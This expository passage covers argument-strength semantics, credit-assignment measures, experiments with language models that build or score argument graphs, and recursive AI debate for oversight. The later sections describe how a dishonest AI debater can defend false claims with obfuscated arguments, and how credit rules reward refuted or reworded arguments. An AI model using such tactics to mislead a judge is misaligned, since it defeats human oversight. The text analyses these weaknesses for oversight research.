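| | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | −0.375 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.3125 |
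| Evidence | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.0625 |

Removal attributes the whole loss to the objection and a further third of it to the evidence, so its figures add up to more than the loss. The Shapley values and the intrinsic figures both add up to exactly the loss, though the intrinsic figures do so only by coincidence. The gradients are rates of change, not amounts of strength. A gradient of −0.25 means that raising an argument's base score by 0.01 would lower the claim's strength by 0.0025.

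### Two supporters that are each enough

Suppose a claim with a base score of 0.5 has two supporters of strength 1. Under DF-QuAD,

σ(c) = 1 − 0.5(1 − y₁)(1 − y₂)

so the claim's strength is 1. It is still 1 if we remove either supporter, and removal gives each of them 0. The gradient for the first supporter is 0.5(1 − y₂), which is also 0. Yet the claim has gained 0.5, and nothing else in the graph could have caused it. A judge who discarded every argument with zero credit would discard the entire case.

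The Shapley value avoids this because it also measures each supporter's effect without the other. The supporter added first contributes 0.5 and the second contributes nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each 0.25.

The problem also arises with strengths below 1. With two supporters of strength 0.9, removal credits each with 0.045 and Shapley credits each with 0.2475. Rules that add strengths have a milder form of the problem. Under quadratic energy, two supporters of strength 1 raise the claim by 0.4, and removal credits each with 0.15, while Shapley credits each with 0.2. With ten such supporters, removal credits each with about 0.001 and Shapley with about 0.05. Kampik and colleagues consider the tiny removal figures misleading, since the ten supporters together raise the claim by almost 0.5.

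### Principles for contribution functions

Kampik and colleagues test the four functions against these principles:

- Directionality: an argument with no path to the claim contributes 0.
- Contribution existence: if the claim's strength differs from its base score, at least one argument has a contribution other than 0.
- Quantitative contribution existence: the contributions add up to σ(c) − τ(c).
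- Counterfactuality: a contribution is positive if removing the argument would weaken the claim, negative if it would strengthen the claim, and 0 if it would make no difference.
- Local faithfulness: if a contribution is positive, slightly raising the argument's base score strengthens the claim, and if it is negative, this weakens the claim.

The five semantics checked are quadratic energy, DF-QuAD, the Euler-based rule and two variants. One variant gives DF-QuAD a different influence function, and the other pairs the Euler-based influence function with "top".

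| Principle | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directionality | all five | all five | all five | all five |
| Contribution existence | quadratic*, Euler-based | quadratic*, Euler-based | quadratic, Euler-based | all five |
| Quantitative contribution existence | none | none | none | all five |
| Counterfactuality | all five | none | none | none |
| Local faithfulness | none | none | all five | none |

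The asterisks mark a correction to the paper, which states that both removal functions satisfy contribution existence under quadratic energy. This can fail when some base scores are 0. Suppose x, with a base score of 0.6, supports a claim with a base score of 0.5 and attacks the claim's three other supporters, which have base scores of 0. Another argument, z, has a base score of 0.5 and supports those three. While x is present, the three stay at 0 and x alone raises the claim to 0.63. Without x, z raises each of the three to 0.2, so together they add the same 0.6 that x did, and the claim again reaches 0.63. Removing z or one of the three also leaves the claim at 0.63, so every contribution is 0 although the claim has risen above its base score. The paper's result holds if all base scores lie strictly between 0 and 1.

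No contribution function can satisfy both counterfactuality and local faithfulness on every graph, because the two can require opposite signs. Kampik and colleagues show this with evidence e that supports one supporter of a claim and two of its attackers, where the supporter and both attackers have base scores of 0. If e has a base score of 0.8 and the claim has one of 0.5, the claim's final strength under DF-QuAD is 0.42. Without e it would be 0.5, so e's contribution measured by removal is −0.08, and counterfactuality requires a negative sign. But the gradient with respect to e's base score is +0.3, so local faithfulness requires a positive one. Raising that base score to 0.9, for example, would lift the claim to 0.455, which is still below its strength without e.

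The choice of measure therefore depends on what one wants to know. Removal gives the score as it would have been if nobody had made the argument. The gradient shows which base scores matter most if they are slightly wrong, and the Shapley value divides the whole change among the arguments. These measures can rank arguments very differently, as in the paper's example of a film whose score of 0.85 depends on arguments about its acting, directing and writing. By removal, acting has the largest contribution, at 0.051, and the complaint about the writing has the smallest in size, at −0.004. But the complaint has the largest gradient in absolute terms, at −0.21. Its strength is only 0.02, so deleting it barely changes the score, but the score would fall quickly if somebody showed that the complaint was better founded.

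### The cost of Shapley values

Scoring an argument by removal takes two computations of the claim's strength. An exact Shapley value takes two for every set B, and with n arguments besides the claim there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such sets. For 20 arguments, that is about 524,000 sets per argument, which a computer can manage. For 40, it is about 550 billion.

Sampling random orders gives a good approximation. Each order of n arguments takes n + 1 strength computations and provides one observation for every argument. Adding one argument can't change a strength by more than 1, so the standard error of each estimate after 10,000 orders is at most 0.01. For 40 arguments, that many orders takes about 410,000 computations. The estimates also add up to exactly σ(c) − τ(c), because the changes within each order do.

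### Groups, arrows and rival answers

Another way to reduce the computation is to treat several arguments as one player. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) extends all four functions to sets of arguments. If there are two debaters and each debater's arguments count as one player, each Shapley value is the average of only two changes to the verdict: the change a debater's arguments make on their own, and the change they make when added after the other debater's arguments.

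A group's contribution can have the opposite sign to those of its members. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5 and two witnesses each conclusively support it. If both testify, their similar stories support an objection, with strength 0.3, that they colluded. In the graph, either of two replies can defeat this objection, and each witness's testimony defeats a different reply. Under DF-QuAD, the claim has a strength of 0.85. Removing either witness raises it to 1, so each contributes −0.15. Removing both lowers it to 0.5, so together they contribute +0.35. Naudot and colleagues find that such reversals can occur with removal, intrinsic removal and Shapley values under all five semantics.

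Group credits add up to the claim's total rise in strength only if the grouping stays the same throughout. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5 and three supporters of strength 1. Under DF-QuAD, each supporter has a Shapley value of 0.167. If two of them are treated as one player, that pair has a value of 0.25, and so does the third supporter. Adding the pair's 0.25 to the third supporter's earlier value of 0.167 gives 0.417, which is less than the claim's total rise of 0.5.

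One can also credit arrows instead of arguments. Al Anaissy and colleagues do this for graphs with only attacks. The players are the attacks on a single argument, and their credits add up to that argument's total loss of strength. An argument with five attackers has only 32 sets of attacks to consider, however large the rest of the graph is. To find the impact of a more distant argument, they multiply the credits along each path and count the result as negative if the number of attacks is odd. The method can also expose odd behaviour in a semantics, such as an attack in their example that raises its target's strength by 0.11 under the counting semantics.

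The same calculation works for supports, and it explains why the evidence e above has a contribution of only −0.08. If e's three arrows are the players, its support for the claim's supporter gets +0.40 and its support for each of the two attackers gets −0.24. The evidence matters a great deal to both sides, and a judge would be wrong to skip it because of its low overall credit.

When two debaters defend rival answers, the judge wants to know why one scored higher. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, subtract an argument's contribution to one claim from its contribution to the other. In their example, an animal has stripes and eats plants. Both facts support "zebra", while the stripes attack "horse" and the diet supports it. With base scores of 0.5 throughout, DF-QuAD gives zebra 0.875 and horse 0.5. Using Shapley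 values, the stripes contribute 0.44 to the gap of 0.375 and the diet contributes −0.06. The diet's contribution is negative because it raises horse's score more than zebra's, as horse has no other supporter.

Yin and colleagues prove that if a method combines an argument's two separate contributions into one number and meets a few mild conditions, that number must be the difference between the contributions. One of the conditions is that the contrast between answers 1 and 3 equals the contrast between 1 and 2 plus the contrast between 2 and 3. With many possible answers, one therefore need only compute the contrasts between neighbours in a list and add these to get the others.

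### What would reverse the verdict

A debater who has lost may want to know what would have to change more than which arguments deserve credit. In their 2026 paper on strength changes, Kampik and colleagues look for new base scores that put chosen arguments in a desired order of strength. The user decides which base scores may change, and the best solution is the one with the smallest total change. To apply an acceptance threshold, one adds an unconnected argument whose base score is the threshold and requires the claim to rank above it.

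DF-QuAD gives a strength of 0.47 to the claim with one attacker of 0.9 and five supporters of 0.3. Lowering the attacker to 0.83 or raising one supporter to 0.58 would bring the claim to 0.5. The attacker needs a much smaller change, so the judge should recheck the attacker's score first. Raising the claim's own base score from 0.5 to 0.54 would be an even smaller change, but it is useless as an explanation because it amounts to believing the claim more at the outset, so the base score should be fixed in a debate.

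Sometimes there is no solution. If none of the adjustable arguments has a path to the claims, changing their base scores can't affect the claims' order. If two claims have the same attackers and supporters and their own base scores are fixed, no change can reverse their order, at least under DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and the Euler-based rule.

Kampik and colleagues used gradient descent to search for solutions on 400 random graphs, arranged in four or five layers and scored with DF-QuAD. When all base scores could change, the search succeeded on at least 99 per cent of graphs of every size. This case is easy, because one can always set the base scores of all the other arguments to 0 and give the claims the desired scores. When only the middle layers could change, success ranged from 24 to 87 per cent, and when only the first layer could, it was at most 3 per cent. A failed search doesn't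 show whether a solution exists, so the method can't yet support the claim that no small change would reverse a verdict on a large graph.

*Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) addresses a separate problem, which is explaining why the order of two claims reversed after an update. It traces the reversal to the arguments that were altered, and distinguishes sufficient, necessary and counterfactual explanations. For example, if a debater adds two objections in one turn and either would have been enough to reverse the order, each objection is a sufficient explanation but neither is a necessary one.

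### Credit in a debate

A judge with time to check only one argument would like to find one whose removal would reverse the verdict by moving the claim's strength across the threshold, here 0.5. In the graph with five supporters, the judge rejects the claim under DF-QuAD at 0.47, and removing the attacker would reverse that verdict by raising the claim to 0.92. Under quadratic energy, the judge accepts the same claim at 0.63. Removing one supporter leaves it at 0.54, but removing any two lowers it to exactly 0.5, which no longer passes. A judge who tested the arguments one by one would find none that reverses the acceptance and would overestimate how secure it is.

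Using contributions as rewards is riskier, because all these functions measure how far an argument moves the score, even if the score moves away from the truth. On questions with known answers, one can avoid this by dividing the improvement in the judge's Brier score among the arguments instead.

Another problem with using Shapley values as rewards is that they can credit refuted arguments. Suppose a debater supports a claim of 0.5 with an argument of strength 1, and the opponent refutes it completely, which returns the claim to 0.5 under DF-QuAD. The argument gets a credit of 0 under the removal method, but its Shapley value is 0.25, because in half of the orders it is added before the refutation and raises the claim to 1. A debater rewarded by Shapley value would therefore gain from making false arguments even if the opponent refuted them all.

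Duplicate arguments distort both functions in opposite directions. The table shows the effect under DF-QuAD when a debater supports a claim of 0.5 with one argument of strength 0.6, then rewords and resubmits it.

| Wordings | Claim's strength | Removal, each | Removal, total | Shapley, each | Shapley, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
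| 3 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.47 |

Under Shapley values, a debater gets more credit for wording an argument three ways (0.47) than for stating it once (0.30). Under removal, repetition reduces the debater's credit, but this is an unreliable safeguard because someone else can repeat the argument. If a second debater on the same side restates it, the first debater's credit falls from 0.30 to 0.12, and the second gets 0.12 without adding anything new.

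Shapley values also let the copyist gain a larger share by rewording the argument again. If each debater submits one wording, each gets 0.21 in credit. If the copyist submits a second, the originator's credit falls to 0.16 and the copyist's rises to 0.31. Treating each debater as one player reduces the advantage only slightly, to 0.17 against 0.29, because DF-QuAD still counts the extra wording as new support. If the judge merges the copies before computing strengths, the claim's strength stays at 0.80 and the debaters have only 0.30 in credit to share. Someone must still decide who gets that credit, and the graph doesn't record who made the argument first.

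## Experiments with language models that build or score argument graphs

Language models can supply the arguments, arrows and base scores that a gradual semantics needs. Since 2024, researchers have tested such systems, mostly on claims whose truth they already know. The experiments measure different things, and success on one measure doesn't imply success on another. Some measure accuracy, which is the share of claims whose strength falls on the correct side of a threshold. Others measure calibration, which means that claims with a strength of 0.7, for example, are true about 70 per cent of the time. Still others measure how closely a model's ranking of arguments matches a chosen semantics, or how far different judges agree. How easily a person can contest a verdict is a separate question.

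### One model arguing both sides

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduces the ArgLLM, a system that judges a claim in four steps.

1. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. At depth 2, it also writes one for and one against each of those, so the graph has seven nodes.
2. The model rates how compelling a case each argument makes, from 0 to 100 per cent. These ratings are the base scores.
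3. The claim itself gets either a neutral base score of 0.5 or the model's own confidence that it is true.
4. DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, and the system answers "true" if this is above 0.5.

In one example, the claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument scores 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70. With a neutral base score of 0.5, the claim's final score would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. The paper gives 0.75, which implies a base score of about 0.71, so most of the rise above 0.5 comes from the model's initial rating of the claim rather than from the arguments.

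Freedman and colleagues turned questions from three existing benchmarks into claims. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical exams. Each test set had 250 true and 250 false claims. They tested Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o mini, with GPT-4o added on MedClaim. The table shows some of the accuracies in per cent. The first three columns of figures are for simpler methods, which ask the model whether the claim is true, ask it for a confidence score, or ask it to reason step by step.

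| Model and claims | Direct question | Confidence score | Step by step | ArgLLM, neutral start, depth 1 | ArgLLM, own score, depth 1 | ArgLLM, own score, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, Truthful | 77 | 77 | 76 | 72 | 81 | 78 |
| GPT-4o mini, Truthful | 78 | 79 | 79 | 74 | 81 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini, Strategy | 77 | 74 | 75 | 66 | 74 | 75 |
| GPT-4o mini, Med | 74 | 71 | 72 | 62 | 71 | 71 |
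| GPT-3.5-turbo, Med | 67 | 57 | 67 | 56 | 57 | 57 |
| GPT-4o, Med | 85 | 82 | 85 | 74 | 83 | 80 |

Across the 22 combinations of model and dataset, even the best of the four ArgLLM versions for each combination beats direct questioning only nine times, ties three times and loses ten times. With 500 claims, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The results support the paper's description of the method as comparable to step-by-step prompting, but they don't show that arguing improves accuracy.

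GPT-4o's results on MedClaim give the most reason to doubt that stronger models will make better use of the graph. It is right 85 per cent of the time when asked directly, but only 74 per cent when the verdict depends solely on how it scores one argument for and one against. Freedman and colleagues suggest that even powerful models may be limited at writing and scoring arguments without special training. These models are all far behind today's best, so the gap may have grown or shrunk.

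### What the arguments add

Using the model's own confidence as the claim's base score, instead of a neutral value, raises accuracy by an average of 5.7 points across all 22 combinations at depth 1. Adding the two arguments to that confidence raises average accuracy by only 0.3 points over the confidence alone.

Even this small gain may be partly due to the choice of prompts. In a pilot with Mistral and Mixtral on TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim, Freedman and colleagues tried nine pairs of prompts for writing and scoring arguments. Depending on the pair, adding arguments to the model's confidence changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +2.5 points, and for the main test they used the pair that gained 2.5. In that test, the same two models again gained about 2 points on the same two datasets, but the other 18 combinations gained nothing on average.

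The choice of semantics mattered even less, since average accuracy was practically the same when Freedman and colleagues repeated the test with quadratic energy. For the neutral start at depth 1, it was identical, because both rules then accept the claim exactly when the supporter scores higher than the attacker. The rules can disagree when the model gives the claim its own starting score. Under DF-QuAD, a claim that starts at 0.8 falls below 0.5 once the attacker outscores the supporter by more than 0.375. Under quadratic energy, the attacker must lead by more than 0.77, so the arguments overturn the model's initial rating less often.

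None of these results measures calibration. A system that gave every true claim 0.51 and every false one 0.49 would have perfect accuracy, but its strengths would be badly calibrated as probabilities. The ArgLLM scoring prompt instructs the model to give well-calibrated ratings, but of how compelling an argument is rather than how likely the claim is to be true. Since the correct answers are known, it would be easy to compare the Brier score of the strengths with that of the model's confidence alone.

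### Several models in one graph

An ArgLLM's arguments and scores share the blind spots of the model that produced them. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce this problem by using several models. Three small ones (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini) each write up to three arguments for or against a claim, in any combination, and MArgE merges the resulting argument trees into one. A stronger model, GPT-4o mini, rates each argument with one of seven labels, which convert to base scores from 0.05 to 0.95. The claim's base score is either 0.5 or GPT-4o mini's rating of it. DF-QuAD then computes the verdict.

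| Accuracy in per cent | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4 | 64.2 | 57.0 |
| MArgE, neutral start, depth 1 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini rates the claim, depth 2 | 83.7 | 80.4 | 73.3 |

Again, the claim's base score matters most. Using GPT-4o mini to rate the claim raises accuracy by 13.3 points on average, so the fairest comparison for the full system is with GPT-4o mini alone. The full system scores 3.5 points higher on TruthfulClaim and 1.0 higher on StrategyClaim, but 2.7 lower on MedClaim. Ng and colleagues suggest that the small models have too little medical knowledge to contribute good arguments.

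Merging similar arguments from different models lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. This result is weak evidence about flooding a debate with repeated arguments, because the three models were meant to be helpful and had no incentive to repeat arguments.

The choice of semantics mattered more here than in the single-model test, but only when GPT-4o mini set the claim's base score. DF-QuAD was then between 3 and 6 points more accurate than quadratic energy, while with a neutral base score they were within 1.5 points of each other. A likely explanation is that DF-QuAD leaves the claim close to its base score when both sides have several strong arguments. Suppose GPT-4o mini rates a claim as probably true, which gives it a base score of 0.75, and the claim has three supporters and five attackers of strength 0.8 each. DF-QuAD lowers the score only to 0.74, while quadratic energy lowers it to 0.21.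 If GPT-4o mini knows more than the models that wrote the arguments, the semantics that changes its rating less will be right more often. This would not be a good reason to prefer DF-QuAD in a debate whose judge knows less than the debaters.

Ng and colleagues also compared MArgE with an ordinary debate between two of the small models, which GPT-4o mini judged after three rounds. The debate's accuracy depended heavily on which model defended the correct answer. On TruthfulClaim, it was 82 or 84 per cent when Llama defended the truth against Phi, depending on who spoke first, but 68 or 59 per cent when they swapped sides. MArgE, which assigns no sides, reached 82 per cent with the same two models. The average of the four debates, 74 per cent, is the more relevant comparison, because in practice nobody knows in advance which debater is defending the truth. However, MArgE scores arguments in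 separate prompts, and at depth 1 these sent GPT-4o mini about eight times as much text as the debates did. Ng and colleagues estimate that scoring several arguments in one prompt would remove about 70 per cent of that text, though it might reduce accuracy.

### Contesting a verdict

The stronger case for these systems is that people can correct them. A user can dispute a model's step-by-step reasoning, but nothing guarantees that the answer will change. In an ArgLLM, the user can change a base score or add an argument and recompute. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, adding an argument on the claim's side or raising its base score never lowers the claim's strength, and doing the same for an argument on the other side never raises it. An argument is on the claim's side if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks.

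In one example, Mixtral wrongly classified a claim as false because of an attacker with a base score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5, as a user who spotted the attacker's fallacy could do, changed the verdict to "true". But the guarantee covers only the direction of the change, not its size. If a claim has attackers of 0.99 and 0.9, lowering the second to 0.5 reduces their combined strength only from 0.999 to 0.995. The guarantee also holds when the user is mistaken, so the same edit can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

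*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) puts this into a web application. Users can see the graph, adjust base scores with a slider, add arguments with a button or through a chat, and upload documents for the model to draw on. They can also set the graph's depth to 1 or 2, allow up to four supporters and four attackers per argument, and choose among DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and the Euler-based rule. The paper demonstrates the system but doesn't study whether users make good corrections.

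Letting users choose the semantics is questionable, because a user who dislikes a verdict can sometimes reverse it by changing this setting, without finding fault with any argument. For example, when one strong attacker faces several weak supporters, DF-QuAD can reject a claim that the other two rules accept.

Dejl and colleagues propose extending their work by using several models at once and letting agents find their own sources. Gorur, Rago and Toni's forecasting system already does both. Its agents use different language models and extract arguments from sources they retrieve.

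### Base scores from the model's own uncertainty

Because base scores matter so much, one might want a better source for them than a number the model writes down. Dejl and colleagues point to a 2025 evaluation in which Kevin Zhou and others tested different ways to quantify uncertainty in ArgLLMs. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* takes one such approach, using the probabilities a language model assigns to words.

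The system uses one model to mark the arguments in the text of a debate and another, Qwen2.5 7B, to rate them and identify attacks and supports. It then computes how predictable each argument's wording is, given the text before it, by averaging the logarithms of the word probabilities. It rescales these averages so that the least predictable argument in the debate gets 0 and the most predictable gets 1. To get an argument's base score, the system adds 1 to its predictability, subtracts the average predictability, and multiplies the result by the argument's rating. It keeps the score between 0 and 1.

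Average log-probability measures how predictable an argument's wording is rather than how sound the argument is, so a cliché can score higher than a surprising fact that settles the question. The rescaling also makes each base score depend on the rest of the debate. If three arguments, all rated 0.6, have average log-probabilities of −2, −3 and −4, the third gets a base score of 0.3. If somebody adds a line of near-gibberish with an average of −12, the third argument's score rises to 0.675, although nothing about it has changed. The quadratic energy semantics satisfies independence, but a debater could still influence an unrelated argument's strength by manipulating the base scores.

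The strengths of the arrows also come from probabilities. If the model gives 0.7 to "attack", 0.2 to "support" and 0.1 to "unrelated", the attack gets a weight of 0.7 − (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.4. This weight measures the model's confidence that the arrow is an attack, not how much the attack weakens its target. The late-scores objection could therefore have a weight near 1, because it is plainly an attack even though it is trivial.

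The system also extracts who said what and on which topic, and stores this in a description logic, a formal language for facts about categories and relations. A user can add general rules, such as that no party is both left-wing and right-wing, and ask for the strongest left-wing arguments on climate. To test the scoring, the researchers wrote ten debates of about 320 words each and compared the system's scores with those from prompting alone. They consider their distribution of scores more meaningful, but a better distribution doesn't show that higher-scoring arguments are better.

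### Recovering a ranking from raw dialogue

The judge in an ordinary AI debate reads text and sees no graph, so it is useful to know whether a language model's judgement resembles what a semantics would compute. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* tests this with debates that already have argument graphs: three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, with 39, 33 and 11 arguments, and 19 online debates from DebatePedia, with about 13 arguments each. The researchers removed the arrows, gave models the arguments as a numbered list, and asked for a ranking by strength. They compared this ranking with the one QuAD produces when every argument has a base score of 0.5.

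The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. With a plain prompt, their average rank correlation with QuAD on DebatePedia was 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Adding three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised the average to 0.46, and GPT-4o reached 0.54. On the play, the same prompt gave 0.43 for the shortest act and about 0.3 for the two longer ones. Examples also helped the models reconstruct the arrows, and prompts that improved the reconstruction tended to improve the ranking.

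Shuffling the arguments into other orders consistent with the same graph lowered Llama 3 70B's correlation under the best prompt from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. With the plain prompt, models also ranked short arguments more accurately (0.42 for the shortest quarter) than longer ones (0.11 for the third quarter). Worked examples with reasoning almost removed the effect of length, but the models still did worst on the earliest arguments in a debate.

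A model can have a low correlation with QuAD in this study and still judge arguments well, because giving every argument the same base score removes all information about which arguments are true. If a model ranks a false but unanswered argument low, its ranking differs from QuAD's but may well be right. QuAD also gives every unanswered argument exactly 0.5, so when a debate has several of them, there is no correct order among them. The study shows how well models track the structure of a debate. Its results on shuffling are more worrying for debate than the low correlations, since a judge's verdict shouldn't depend on the order in which the arguments are listed.

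### Ranking from pairwise attacks

Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, use language models only for small judgements and leave the ranking to a formula. A judge model reads two arguments at a time and scores from 0 to 1 how strongly the first attacks the second. For a debate with 40 arguments, that takes 1,560 scores. If w(i, j) is the strength of i's attack on j, the default rule is

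s(j) = (1 + 0.6 × defence of j) / (1 + attack on j)

where the attack on j is the sum of w(i, j) × s(i) over all attackers i. The defence of j is a similar sum over arguments that attack j's attackers, with the weights of the two attacks multiplied together. The formula repeats until the scores settle. Without the defence term, it is the h-categorizer with weighted attacks.

The six judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-5.2 Chat and MiMo-V2-Flash, the most recent models in any of these experiments. They ranked 7,000 machine-written arguments from 300 debates. When each judge ranked a whole debate directly, two judges put about two thirds of the pairs of arguments in the same order. With GRASP, they agreed on 81 per cent of pairs. Explaining to the judges what kind of strength to look for didn't increase their agreement, and in debates with turns it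 reduced agreement to 53 per cent, barely better than chance.

Most of the improvement comes from the pairwise scores, not the semantics. GRASP's rankings have a correlation of about −0.96 with the total attack on each argument, a figure that ignores the attackers' strengths and any defence. One variant, which rescales the attacks first, matches that total almost perfectly and still produces 80 per cent agreement.

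Agreement between judges also doesn't show that their scores are accurate, since judges who ranked arguments by word count would agree completely. Better evidence that the pairwise scores are meaningful comes from 12 pages of a debating website where people had written a counterpoint to each point. The judges gave these counterpoints an average attack score of 0.76, compared with 0.38 for other arguments. But the highest-scoring attacker of a point was its own counterpoint only 23 per cent of the time.

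The defence term could let a debater raise the score of their own claim by making a weak objection to it and refuting that objection repeatedly. An argument that nobody attacks scores 1. Suppose an objection attacks a claim at full strength and a single unattacked reply refutes the objection. The objection scores 1/2, and the claim scores 1.6 / 1.5 = 1.07, more than if nobody had objected. With five such replies, the claim scores 3.4. The defence term therefore violates monotony, as well as the paper's condition that an attacked argument shouldn't outrank an unattacked one. The proof that the scores converge also doesn't cover the settings used in the experiments. If the attacks on some argument add up to 5, the proof requires multiplying them by at most 0.05, but the experiments multiply them by 1.

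Misra and colleagues say that GRASP doesn't measure truth or persuasiveness. In 5,717 online debates, human voters found the side with the higher total score more convincing 49 per cent of the time. An older and much smaller model, RoBERTa, built the graphs for that test, so graphs from the six judges might predict the votes better.

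## Probabilities for subclaims in recursive AI debate

A language model that scores arguments for an ArgLLM or for GRASP faces no penalty for wrong scores, but prover-estimator debate adds one. In this form of recursive debate, one AI system splits a claim into subclaims, the other assigns probabilities to them, and the first earns reward by showing where those probabilities are wrong. The method is meant to fix a weakness in the original proposal. In the dispute over counting primes, Bob could always point to a half of the range where Alice's count was false, but in many disputes he knows that one of the subclaims is false and can't tell which.

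### Flaws that neither debater can find

Suppose Alice dishonestly claims that a very large number N is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from the Miller-Rabin test, which is fast, that N isn't prime, but there is no publicly known fast way to find its factors. A number that isn't prime always has a factor no larger than its square root, so Alice splits the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that exactly one of these ten subclaims is false, but neither knows which one.

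In the original form of recursive debate, Bob has to choose a subclaim to challenge. If the factor is equally likely to lie in each range, he picks the false subclaim one time in ten. Alice then splits that range into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. The chance that he picks the false subclaim in all three of the first three rounds is 1 in 1,000.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) uses a similar example to explain obfuscated arguments. An argument is obfuscated when both debaters know it is flawed but neither can feasibly find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied.

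They also describe how a debater can defend a false statement F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If A is false, the second claim is trivially true. The debater can then split each claim in a similar way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

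Obfuscated arguments are hard to police because honest arguments can look the same. A true conclusion may depend on a thousand necessary steps, and an opponent can insist that one of them is probably wrong without saying which. A judge who checks a random step will find it correct every time in the honest argument and 999 times in 1,000 in the obfuscated one. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident in a step to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a wrong one, either because the argument is small or because it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

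Barnes and Christiano doubted that the factoring argument would fool anyone, because an honest debater could explain why failing to find a factor proves little. They found no similar way to show that the physics arguments were flawed.

Their experiments also exposed a problem with stating a separate probability for each subclaim. Suppose Bob knows that one of two claims is false but not which. He is right to give each 50 per cent, but those two figures alone don't rule out that both claims are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters take the earlier answers into account. Bob would give the first claim 50 per cent, and the second 0 per cent if the first is true.

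### The protocol step by step

In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to do the search. Alice, the prover, splits the claims and chooses which subclaim to debate next. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely the different combinations of answers are. In the July 2026 version, which corrected the original paper, a debate goes as follows.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability p that the right answer is yes. A random draw then comes out as yes with probability p, and Alice gets a small initial reward if it agrees with her answer.
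2. Alice declares that p is too low, too high or about right.
3. She splits the current claim into q subclaims. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand determines the answer to the claim from the answers to the subclaims. It might say that all of them must be true, or that most of them must be.
4. Bob states a joint distribution, meaning a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims.
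5. A random draw from this distribution selects one combination, and the rule turns it into a result of 1 (true) or 0 (false) for the claim. If Alice said "too low", she receives the round's stake times (result − p). If she said "too high", she receives the stake times (p − result). Bob loses whatever she gains.
6. Alice chooses a subclaim. Its marginal probability, which is the total probability of all the combinations in which it is true, becomes the new p, and the debate returns to step 2.
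7. After d rounds a human judges the remaining claim, and this judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Step 5 checks whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. If he gave a claim a probability of 0.3 but his probabilities for its subclaims imply 0.9, Alice gains 0.6 of the stake on average if she said "too low". If his probabilities are consistent, she gains nothing on average in that round, but she can take the dispute to a subclaim and eventually to the human.

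Bob is like a bookmaker who must quote odds and then let Alice bet on either side. His safest estimate is the true probability, or at least one that Alice can't tell from it. This gives him an incentive to be accurate even though nobody scores his estimates with a proper scoring rule and the human checks only one claim, at the end.

### Ten subclaims, exactly one of them false

In the factoring example, Bob knows that N isn't prime, so he starts with p = 0. For the ten ranges, he gives a probability of 0.1 to each of the ten combinations in which exactly one subclaim is false, and 0 to all other combinations. Each subclaim then has a marginal probability of 0.9. N is prime only if all ten subclaims are true, and Bob gives that combination a probability of 0, which agrees with his initial p.

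Alice can choose any range. If a human could check it directly, she would gain nothing on average by disputing Bob's 0.9. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.1 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.9 with probability 0.1, and if she says it is too high, the gains and losses are reversed. If the range needs splitting first, Bob spreads his remaining doubt of 0.1 over ten smaller ranges by giving each of them 0.99, and he never has to find the factor.

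The other methods do less well with the same ten figures of 0.9.

| Method | Value of the claim | Assumption about dependence | Who supplies the numbers | Reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the ten probabilities | 0.35 | the subclaims are independent | whoever makes the estimate | none |
| DF-QuAD with ten supporters | almost 1 | each subclaim is a separate reason for the claim | voters, users or a language model | none |
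| Constellation approach, with a probability for each whole graph | 0 | any that the modeller specifies | the modeller | none |
| Prover-estimator debate | 0 | any that Bob specifies | Bob | Alice profits from errors she can detect |

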